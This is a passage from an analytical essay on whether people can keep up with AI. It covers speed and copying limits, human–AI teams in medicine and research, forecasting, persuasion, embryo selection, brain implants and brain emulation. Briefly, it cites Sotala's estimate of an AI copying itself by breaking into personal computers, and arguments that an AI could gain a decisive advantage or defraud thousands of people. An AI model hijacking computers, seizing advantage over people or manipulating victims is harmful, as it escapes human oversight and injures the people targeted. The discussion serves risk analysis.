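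Negotiation fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view best. If a trade union needs three days to consult its members, a negotiator who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait. The negotiator can use the time to consider many more possible replies, but what the union will accept may depend on things that nobody can work out by thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think existing tests reveal little about this because the subjects give up little or nothing, such as a £20 bonus that they could give to charity.

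The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of AI, disputes the prediction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that some errors are unavoidable but, like Scott Alexander, doubts that people have already reached the limit. Someone who had met only the people of one village could not have predicted how charismatic Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan would be. That is a good reason not to be confident about the limit, but it concerns the quality of an AI's arguments rather than its speed. For a negotiator, copying may be more useful than speed, since one skilled agent could be copied to bargain with thousands of suppliers at once and keep track of what each had conceded.

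Another worry about speed, which does not depend on any particular job, is that AI could make events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices. AI Impacts includes this in its list of arguments about AI risk, along with the reply that AI can speed up people's part in decisions. An assistant that reduces a thousand pages to two already does that, though people still need time to decide.

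Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change mainly for a different reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed at which people and organizations change will limit the transformation of society more than AI's capabilities will. This is plausible for hospitals and schools, but OpenAI did not have to wait for anyone else to change before it started 10,000 agents. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself.

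### Limits on both sides

Faster thinking doesn't speed up the rest of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself for a few hours and became better than any person. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. Self-driving cars took so long partly because the software needed far more experience than a person does to learn the same skill, and future AI may need less. This reply is strong for skills that people already learn quickly but weaker for drug trials, because even a perfect learner would have to wait three years to find out what a drug does to patients after three years.

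Amdahl's law gives an idea of how much such waiting matters. A drug with the longest times given earlier takes 15 years to develop, including six and a half years of trials. If an AI could do everything before the trials instantly, the drug would still take six and a half years, so development would be only 2.3 times as fast. The actual speedup would be smaller, because the earlier stages include laboratory work, which also takes time.

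Copies need chips and electricity. In 2012 Sotala estimated that an AI could run about 12,000 copies of itself by breaking into personal computers, if it could take over as many computers as the best hackers of the time did and each was a hundred times more powerful than a 2012 computer. OpenAI ran almost as many agents for 88 hours at a cost of $5 million. At that rate, running them for a year would cost about $500 million. To run many more, somebody has to build data centers, chip factories and power plants, and an AI would have to wait for them just as a person would. But if the hardware already exists when better software arrives, which Sotala calls a hardware overhang, the number of copies can jump at once.

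These limits slow both sides, but they don't make them equal. If two laboratories each have to wait a year for an experiment's result, the one that can do a hundred years of thinking beforehand will probably choose a better experiment. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI that is much better than humans in only one or two respects might gain a decisive advantage, as groups of people have often done with fairly small leads in technology or planning. But those groups had their own farms, workshops and soldiers. An AI that depends on people for every chip is in a much weaker position, however fast it thinks.

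### Who directs the copies

OpenAI used all of these advantages in the Navier–Stokes run. Its staff chose the problem, decided when to move agents to it, and published the result under the company's name. If agents do what people ask, anyone who can start 10,000 of them has speed, copying and shared learning as tools. In July 2026, Narayanan ended a talk on the future of work with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence". The important difference between people would then be whether they can spend several million dollars on a problem.

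This is a good objection to the idea that being software is enough to put AI ahead of people. But the person in charge gets the copies' results, not their abilities. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 3,000 working years to read what the agents wrote about Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's staff had Codex pick out the useful ideas, so AI did part of the directing too. They could rely on the final proof because Lean had checked it, and people only had to make sure that it proved the right statement. Nobody has a checker like that for a business strategy or a peace treaty, so the person in charge has to either understand the work or trust the agents.

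## Whether people working with AI keep up with AI alone

People who direct AI agents could fall far behind AI working alone, even though they can draw on nearly all of the agents' abilities. They can slow the work down, because agents have to wait while people read and decide, and they can make the result worse by overruling an agent that was right.

### Tools and agents

Katja Grace of AI Impacts doubts that AI agents must get far ahead of people who have the same abilities in the form of tools, though she does not claim that people would win. She argues that if the gap is small, there is less pressure to let AI systems take over, so people would lose control more slowly. A government could then offset the pressure by, for example, subsidizing human involvement.

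Grace grants that agents have three advantages over a person with a tool. First, as already mentioned, there may be no tool with the same ability. Second, an agent knows what the whole job is for and can fit each step to that goal, which a tool that handles one part of the job can't do. Third, people use their own abilities more smoothly than they use tools. Someone who multiplies quickly in their head will do it many times a day when other people wouldn't bother to get out a calculator.

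She expects this smoothness to matter mainly for small, quick tasks. Fast mental arithmetic may save money on groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to find a calculator. So in 2022 she thought agents might have a substantial advantage in rapid dealings with people and in fast-changing strategic situations, while tool AI would do most large one-off jobs, such as advanced science.

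That picture of science already looks dated. The 10,000 OpenAI systems that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem were agents, but they were also tools in the sense that matters for Grace's argument, because they worked on what OpenAI's staff gave them. When the best AI for a large job is an agent that takes instructions, the comparison is between that agent steered by a person and the same agent working alone.

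Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Grace. They claim that people who have AI are in no useful sense less intelligent than the AI, because people can make other intelligences part of their own. Another argument for this claim is that a person who has the AI can always do at least as well as the AI alone, since the person can simply let it act.

A person working with an AI can match it by always letting it decide, but then they contribute nothing. Every improvement in AI would also count as an improvement in people, however little they had to do with it. Overruling the AI improves the result only if the person can tell when it is wrong.

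Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a person has to approve every action, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and the person either starts approving actions without checking them or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. They would rather have people specify what they want, audit AI systems before and during use, and step in when monitoring detects something unusual.

### How much human steps slow the work

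Suppose that people keep a share *h* of the original work for themselves and AI does the rest *s* times as fast as people did. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law again, with the human share in place of the work that has to happen in sequence. Suppose a job used to take a person 100 hours, and an AI works 100 times as fast. If people keep 10 hours of the work, the AI does the other 90 hours' worth in 0.9 hours. The job then takes 10.9 hours, about nine times as fast as before. If people keep only one hour, the job takes just under two hours, about 50 times as fast as before.

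| Share of the work that people keep | Speedup if AI is 100 times as fast | Speedup if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 |
| None | 100 | 1,000 |

When the AI becomes ten times faster, a team in which people still do 10% of the work speeds up only slightly. AI alone goes from being about 11 times as fast as that team to about 100 times as fast. To keep up, people have to hand more of the work to the AI each time it improves.

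The formula leaves out work that exists only because AI is involved, such as checking its output. If people keep one hour of the original job and spend another four checking the AI's work, the speedup falls from 50 to about 17. The formula also leaves out delays that neither people nor AI can shorten, which narrow the gap between the team and AI alone. Suppose that 20 of the 100 hours are spent waiting for a chemical reaction. AI alone then needs 20.8 hours, and a team whose members keep 10 hours of the work needs 30.7. AI alone is only about one and a half times as fast as the team, rather than 11 times as fast. People should therefore keep up best in work that depends on slow physical processes, such as drug development, and worst in work that is almost entirely thinking.

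If AI alone is only slightly ahead of people working with AI, that might not be enough to make people hand over the work, since they can't be sure what AI systems value. Grace considers that uncertainty a serious disadvantage in an employee. A hospital might well accept a process that takes 50% longer if people it trusts stay involved, but it would find a process that was a hundred times as fast much harder to turn down.

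Narayanan and Kapoor call letting AI do larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation", but they expect companies to hold back because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This deters companies as long as leaving people out causes errors that harm the company itself. If AI becomes reliable enough that a company seldom regrets leaving people out, the company will still be tempted but will have less reason to resist.

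### Whether people make the result better

In chess, people working with computers kept up with computers alone for some years. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which people played with a computer's help, and the best of these teams could beat the strongest programs. By about 2013 the programs had become so good that a human partner no longer improved their play.

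*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on a much wider range of tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding AI usually helped when people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made the result worse when the AI was better. Teams fell furthest behind on decisions, such as judging whether a review was fake, and did better at creating things such as text, though only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

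The experiments predate today's models, so their averages are weak evidence of how teams perform now. The finding that results depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task is more likely to last, since it has a simple explanation. People who are better than the AI can usually spot its mistakes, and people who are worse often can't. If so, once AI overtakes people at a task, their involvement may start to make the results worse.

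*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial that tested 50 doctors on written medical cases. Doctors who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly more than the 74% scored by those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, got better results from combining clinicians and AI by changing how they worked together. In their study of 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%. Those who worked with the AI scored 82% or 85%, depending on whose opinion came first, and the AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the teams and the AI alone was too small to rule out chance.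 A good procedure can therefore bring people working with AI close to the AI's own score, but even here there was no sign that the clinicians improved on it.

In a hospital, a person can improve an AI's diagnosis by supplying information, even if they are the weaker judge of what it means. Tests on written cases leave out this contribution. A study in *Science* gave OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, the records of emergency patients. According to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026), it reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, against 55% for physicians. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) noted that the model worked from text alone, while clinicians also have to attend to images, sounds and the way a patient behaves. Somebody had to examine the patients and write down what they found before the model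 could start. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advised clinicians to treat such models as a source of second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients.

### What the doctors could look up

Results from Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO show a much larger gap between AI and doctors, and also show how much such a gap depends on the doctors' tools. The test, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe in *SDBench*, begins with a short case summary that doesn't give away the diagnosis. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders medical tests, one step at a time. A program called the gatekeeper answers from the full case record, or invents a realistic result if the record doesn't have one. Another program grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, counting 4 or 5 as correct, and the benchmark also adds up the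 cost of the tests. This is closer to a doctor's work than a multiple-choice exam, since much of the skill is in deciding what to find out next.

MAI-DxO runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors who propose and debate diagnoses. In results Microsoft published in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park (2026) reports in *"Better Than a Doctor"*, written for the Korean news site inews24, that doctors who could use textbooks and search the internet were right 36% of the time, and those without any references 22%. On cases from emergency admissions in the United States, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

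The comparison was even more lopsided in an earlier version of the study. In 2025, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reported an accuracy of 80% for MAI-DxO, or 85.5% when Microsoft configured it for maximum accuracy, and an average of 20% for physicians. Those physicians could not consult textbooks, colleagues or generative AI (Fortune, 2025). In the 2026 results, textbooks and internet searches narrowed a 61-point gap by 14 points, or a little under a quarter.

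Doctors with better tools or colleagues to consult might have closed more of the gap with the AI. Syzov (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors in Complex Cases*, reports that Microsoft's panel of AI agents competed against generalists working alone, although specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard. Syzov also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's panel method added some more. Any doctor with a subscription to one of those models would have that part of the advantage too.

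The published results do not include doctors working with MAI-DxO. They show that the system is far ahead of a generalist with the tools of about 2010, but not how it compares with a doctor who has the tools of 2026. International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026) reports that Microsoft is preparing a study at a Boston hospital to test how the technology performs alongside clinicians. If the study also included an AI-only group, with the AI's diagnosis recorded before any clinician saw it, it would show whether clinicians improve on that diagnosis.

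### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared people and AI on part of what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The eight tasks came from AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model. The person or AI being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the program, ran it and reported back, so that good programmers would have no advantage. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for running AI, within 120 hours overall.

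Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, from organizations that included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to spend 4 to 16 hours beforehand reviewing research in the field. The experts had the coding agent, the chip and the internet. They could use AI for programming but not to design experiments or interpret results, which was the skill that the test measured.

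The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, so it needed about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied greatly across the eight tasks. The model's attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123, including pay. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results, regardless of time taken, has doubled only about every 15 months. So far, AI's lead over these experts has grown mainly because it reaches good results sooner.

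The experts were still better at one thing, checking whether a result would hold. The strongest of them first measured how much a score varied when they repeated an experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. A model working with an expert who did only these checks might well produce better research than either could alone, but Jaffe and Sherburn did not test such a team.

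One of their experiments does bear on Grace's argument. If agents gain a lot from knowing the purpose of every step and having all their abilities in one mind, a model that does everything itself should beat one that must send written instructions to a separate programmer. Opus 4.8 did about equally well both ways, with 0.84 times the experts' efficiency when it gave instructions and 0.80 times when it did its own programming. The uncertainty is wide, and the programmer knew what the task was for, which an ordinary tool would not. Working alone cost about half as much, at $101 per attempt instead of $190. But on research tasks that take days, there was no sign that having one agent make the choices and another carry them out hurt performance. A person who chooses the experiments could presumably work with a coding agent this way too, though more slowly.

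The tasks gave the models a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The experts had not faced this harder version, so the fall doesn't mean that the model was worse than they would have been. The tasks also didn't require anyone to choose which problem was worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check whether submissions contained anything new to the scientific literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods, and no submission from the models or the experts counted as an invention.

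In August 2026 Anthropic tested how well AI models judge which research is worth doing. Its benchmark, TASTE, has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and models must predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. People appear to be ahead on this test, but any disagreement with the researchers counts as a mistake, so a model with better judgment than theirs would also lose points. In TasteVal, such a model would have got better results.

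### Room above the human level

How far AI can pull ahead also depends on how much room there is to do better than people, which Grace calls headroom. No machine can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, because the player can always force a draw. In other cases, people have already achieved most of what is possible. Grace suggests that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so an AI that designed them twice as fast would still not make forks that are twice as good. Some problems also become impossibly hard just beyond what people can do. For example, small disturbances in the atmosphere grow so quickly that AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people with computers can.

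Other tasks seem to leave plenty of room to improve on human performance. People can hold only a few digits in mind, so it was predictable that a machine would outdo them at arithmetic. People also often reason about one subject with mental habits suited to another. Grace, for example, notices that she uses her intuitions about water to think about economies. Jobs limited mainly by thinking time, such as much of mathematics, also leave room for improvement.

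Contests are a special case because a player can always gain by being a little better than the opponent. But if both sides improve, neither may end up better off. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing brilliant AI defense lawyers, with trials turning out much as they did before. An AI that is far better at law than any person therefore gives its user a large edge only over someone without a similar AI.

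AI has less room to outperform people when they are more skilled or have better tools. On Microsoft's hardest cases, a general doctor with textbooks and internet searches scored 64 points below perfect, and MAI-DxO scored 47 points higher than the doctor. A team of specialists with good AI tools would score closer to perfect than the general doctor did, but nobody has measured how much closer.

Sometimes researchers can measure the limit itself. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of the experiments in TasteVal. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because training an AI model involves chance. To measure this unavoidable error, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each. A crude forecast simply guesses that the next score will equal the last one. Models have closed about half the gap between that forecast and the limit, and on the current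 trend they would close 90% of it by late 2030.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor give forecasting and persuasion as examples of tasks with little headroom. Besides the prediction about persuasion described earlier, they predicted in 2025 that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of people with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

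The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the forecasts of people and language models, has the most relevant evidence on forecasting. By the middle of 2026 the best models were more accurate than the median member of the public but still about 20% less accurate than superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Extending the trend in a straight line, the institute expected models to match superforecasters around the middle of 2027. The prediction is about trained people, so models beating the public doesn't refute it, and models matching superforecasters wouldn't either.

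The years after that would be a better test of whether people are as close to the limit as Narayanan and Kapoor think. If they are, models should catch up with the best forecasters and then stop improving. This is hard to settle any sooner because nobody can rerun the same election repeatedly to find out how much of the result was chance. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that they aren't sure how much to allow for known human weaknesses, such as overconfidence and underconfidence. This matters because an AI that was better than people only in this respect would still make better forecasts.

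The best-known result on persuasion concerns opinions and comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models are probably more persuasive.

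But people in an online debate have nothing to lose by changing their minds, and the human debaters had no special training, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI can beat trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. A fair test would pit an AI against experienced salespeople or con artists, with something at stake for the people being persuaded. Researchers could hardly run it with serious stakes, since success would mean harming the participants. Fraud may provide better evidence, if investigators can compare how much money victims lose to AI agents and to human criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor would also have to decide how much to allow for people's limited patience, as they are unsure how much to allow for human weaknesses. A human swindler has to sleep and can talk to only a few people at a time, while an AI could chat amiably with thousands of people for months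 before asking any of them for money.

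## Improving the human brain directly

People might keep up with AI for longer if they could change the brain itself, because even good tools leave it as slow and forgetful as before. Parents could choose embryos with a genetic tendency toward high intelligence, surgeons could connect brains to computers, and scientists might one day copy a whole brain into software.

### Choosing embryos

During in vitro fertilization (IVF), doctors fertilize several eggs outside the body and then place an embryo in the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of thousands of genetic differences, and the parents can pick the embryo with the best score. According to Scott Alexander's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, in 2021 the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen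 with such scores. The company claimed to forecast the risk of illnesses such as diabetes and schizophrenia.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much higher a child's IQ could be if parents selected embryos for intelligence. They assumed that the IQs of one couple's embryos would vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, half that of the whole population. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, they found that the best of ten embryos would average about 11.5 points more than one picked at random.

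That figure assumes that the parents can tell which embryo is best. With a less accurate predictor, the expected gain is

*r* × 7.5 × *m*(*n*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the predictions and the real genetic differences among siblings, and *m*(*n*) is the number of standard deviations by which the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve typically exceeds the average.

| Embryos | Gain if *r* = 1 (IQ points) | Gain if *r* = 0.5 (IQ points) |
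|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 12.2 |

Choosing the best of 1,000 embryos gains only about twice as much as choosing the best of ten. The tenth embryo has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, while the thousandth has a one in a thousand chance and, even if it is the best, is usually only very slightly better than the previous best.

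Real predictors are far from perfect. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* (Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier estimate of a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique of the industry, puts the gain from ten embryos at no more than about 6 points. Some scores can look better than they are because, as Alexander's article explains, some early studies picked up genes that were merely common in well-off families. Those genes are useless for choosing between siblings, so developers have to test whether a score still works within families. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast cancer scores published in September 2026, notes that scores do less well within families than in the general population,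 and does not recommend choosing embryos by them alone.

Most couples also have fewer than ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, on the website of the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, puts the typical number at about five, and the best of them may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Selecting from ten embryos with the best predictor of 2016 would in theory have gained about 3 IQ points. After allowing for the losses in two groups of real patients, that gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Predictors have improved since then, but embryos are still lost in these ways.

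Even a large gain from embryo selection would come late. An embryo that parents choose today will be born in 2027 and could start work as a researcher around 2052. In the TasteVal experiments, the research efficiency of the leading AI models doubled about every three months. It would be a mistake to extend that trend to 2052, but a single year at that rate would multiply efficiency by sixteen.

Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next 50 years. They saw more potential in iterated embryo selection, which fits many generations into a few years. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos and select again. Each round might take six months or less, so a dozen rounds would take up to six years. In theory this could raise intelligence by several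 standard deviations of 15 IQ points each, which no amount of screening in one generation could do.

Laboratories can't yet reliably make human sperm and eggs from stem cells. *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a median forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that the first baby from such cells would be born in 2036. If the first highly selected children were also born that year, they would be ready for research in about 2061, because the technique speeds up selection but doesn't shorten childhood. Parents may also not want to use it, since the final embryo would share less of their DNA than an ordinary child would. In the surveys that the entry cites, only 13 to 28% of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, though approval of IVF itself rose sharply after the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

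Editing genes directly would avoid the need for many embryos, but each edit adds little. Researchers also mostly don't know which of the genetic differences that predict intelligence cause it.

### Connecting the brain to a computer

A brain–computer interface would help people who are already adults. Surgeons place electrodes in or on the brain, and software translates its signals into words or movements. The technology already works well for some people who can't speak or move.

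*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that paralyzes the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software works out the sounds he intends and a language model turns them into words. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words per minute and rated 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct. When he read out set sentences, the system got more than 99% of the words right. Some other patients have communicated faster, but with more mistakes. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, reports that one reached 78 words per minute with a quarter of the words wrong.

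The implant's speed is a great improvement for someone who can hardly speak, but it gives a healthy person no advantage. The 168,000 volunteers in a Finnish study typed 51 words per minute on average (The New York Times, 2024), which is about as fast as the implant.

Better electrodes could probably beat a keyboard, but people may not have much more information to send. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behavior carries only about 10 bits of information per second, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. A very good typist types two words, or about ten characters, per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. On the same assumptions, the man with the implant conveys a little under 5 bits per second.

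The figure is low even for tasks that involve hardly any movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so memorizing one means absorbing 65 bits. A record holder memorized a cube in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's other examples range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. The estimate could therefore be several times too low for some kinds of thinking. But a single eye can take in about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain still discards nearly everything it receives.

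The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times that the estimate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter in a contest with AI.

### Merging with AI

Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly so that people could merge with AI. In a 2018 interview that Zheng and Meister quote, he said that people "have a bandwidth problem" because communicating through fingers is too slow. In his view, a fast enough connection would let people live in symbiosis with AI instead of competing with it.

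Bostrom argued against brain implants in chapter 2 of his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. Brain surgery can cause infections, bleeding and loss of mental abilities, so healthy people would need a very large benefit to accept it, and they can already get most of the benefits by looking at a screen. The eye sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and much of the brain is specialized for making sense of them. More data would not make anyone think faster unless the parts of the brain that do the thinking improved too. Those parts are most of the brain, and an artificial replacement for them would be a human-level AI, which would work just as well outside the skull.

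Musk's complaint is mainly about getting information out of the brain, which is far slower than taking it in through the eye, so Bostrom's point about vision does not fully answer it. Zheng and Meister's estimate answers it better, since they predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however good the electrodes were, and that a telephone would do just as well. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador likewise told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to get around the limit. Even Matt Angle, writing for the implant company Paradromics, accepts much of this. He calculates in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that merely describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, far more than the mind seems to handle. The body could therefore express more than the mind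 gives it, which counts against the idea that the body holds the mind back.

The evidence doesn't quite rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, and nobody has measured how quickly thoughts form before a person expresses them. But an implant that read such thoughts would also pick up words the person had considered and rejected, so the person would have to spend time confirming which ones they meant. Jiang expects better interfaces to bring large gains early on, especially for patients, and then strongly diminishing ones.

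Jiang is also doubtful about loading skills into the brain. A pianist's skill depends on the size and strength of their hands and on corrections learned over years of practice, so copying one pianist's brain activity into another person's brain would not make that person a pianist. Stimulation might still speed up practice. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could add facts to the brain. Bostrom thought transferring facts from one brain to another was unlikely to work because each brain stores concepts in its own way.

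*Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) proposes using electrodes to connect distant parts of the brain to each other instead of to a computer. This aims to change thinking itself, which Bostrom says a faster connection to a computer would not do. Nobody knows whether a brain could use the extra connections.

People who expect a merger can reply that the brain doesn't need to become faster. The artificial part could do more and more of the thinking, and the person would come to regard it as part of themselves, much as Clark and Chalmers regard Otto's notebook as part of Otto. This could happen, but it would not change how much the biological brain contributes. If the brain supplies a few choices per second and the AI does the rest, the merged person is a human–AI team with a faster connection. If someone spends a tenth of a job typing instructions to an AI, an instantaneous connection would shorten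 the job by at most a tenth, and they would still have to understand the AI's output.

### Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation would remove the biological limits altogether. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal processes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might write just like them, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

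To copy a human brain in software, researchers would first record its activity while the person was alive. After the person died, they would preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph them under an electron microscope. Software would trace every neuron and connection through the images, people would correct its mistakes, and a computer would then run the resulting network. A person copied in full this way could not go on living in their old body.

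By late 2025, researchers had complete wiring diagrams of the brains of a tiny worm and the adult fruit fly, and were correcting one for the larval zebrafish. They could record about a million neurons at once in a mouse. But they had not recorded every signal from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to the others. Computers have run networks nearly the size of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and lacked the connections of a particular brain, so they didn't emulate any person.

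The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in a worm to about $100 in zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammals' neurons are harder to trace because they are larger and have more complicated shapes. Scientists also don't know whether a faithful copy of a brain needs details such as hormones, individual proteins or the cells that surround neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

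AI could speed up work on brain emulation, and software that traces neurons has already helped reduce the cost. But an AI that could solve the remaining problems of neuroscience might well have overtaken human researchers already. If emulation arrived in time, an emulated scientist could be copied and sped up like any other software, with no 25-year wait for each new one to grow up. People who had not been emulated would then have to keep up with emulated people as well as AI.

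### Delaying AI until people catch up

Since each of these methods is slower than AI development, some people want to delay AI until enhancement has had time to work. They usually aim to produce people clever enough to make advanced AI safe, rather than people who can compete with it forever. One participant in *SRG 4*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, suggested that greatly enhanced people might solve problems that threaten humanity's survival, if humanity lasts long enough for them to grow up.

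MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) treats human cognitive enhancement as a serious possibility but leaves open whether it would help. Apart from brain emulation, iterated embryo selection might be the only kind with effects large enough to matter. A much cleverer population might be wise enough to build AI that shares human values, but it might also build dangerous AI sooner, because work on AI capabilities is easier to divide among researchers than work on AI safety. Restraints on AI development would therefore have to continue after the enhanced people had grown up, when they would be better at building AI than anyone today.

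The length of the delay is an even bigger problem. Waiting for embryos chosen today to grow up would delay AI until about 2052 for a gain of a few IQ points, and waiting for iterated selection would delay it until the 2060s, if the technique works at all. Every country able to build advanced AI would have to keep to the agreement for decades, while giving up whatever medicines and other benefits the AI might have brought. A shorter pause could give today's researchers more time to work on safety, but it would end before any of the selected children had finished school.

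## Whether people can take up what AI invents

If nobody can improve the human brain fast enough, people will have to keep up with AI mainly by adopting what it discovers. Those who emphasize how technology spreads expect this to work, because human groups have always copied each other's inventions.

But people who copy an invention usually have a lot in common with its inventors. A company's engineers may have gone to the same universities as the rivals whose product they copy, and the company can hire someone who worked on that product. None of this guarantees that people can follow an AI that thinks much faster than they do, or differently.

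People could miss out on an AI's invention in several ways. The AI or its owner might keep it from them. They might receive it but be unable to use it, for instance if it requires a material that nobody can make. Or they might use it without understanding it well enough to improve it, like cooks who make bitter manioc safe by following a traditional recipe. Such people could live very well, but they would depend on AI for every further improvement.

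### Who owns what AI invents

Katja Grace of AI Impacts expects AI systems that are only moderately better than people to sell their work, which would leave them with no private stock of technology to use against anyone. But other people benefit only if the systems' owners share what they get. A drug company that rents an AI might keep the results private so that only it can build on them. Other people would then fall behind the company, though the AI itself would be no stronger.

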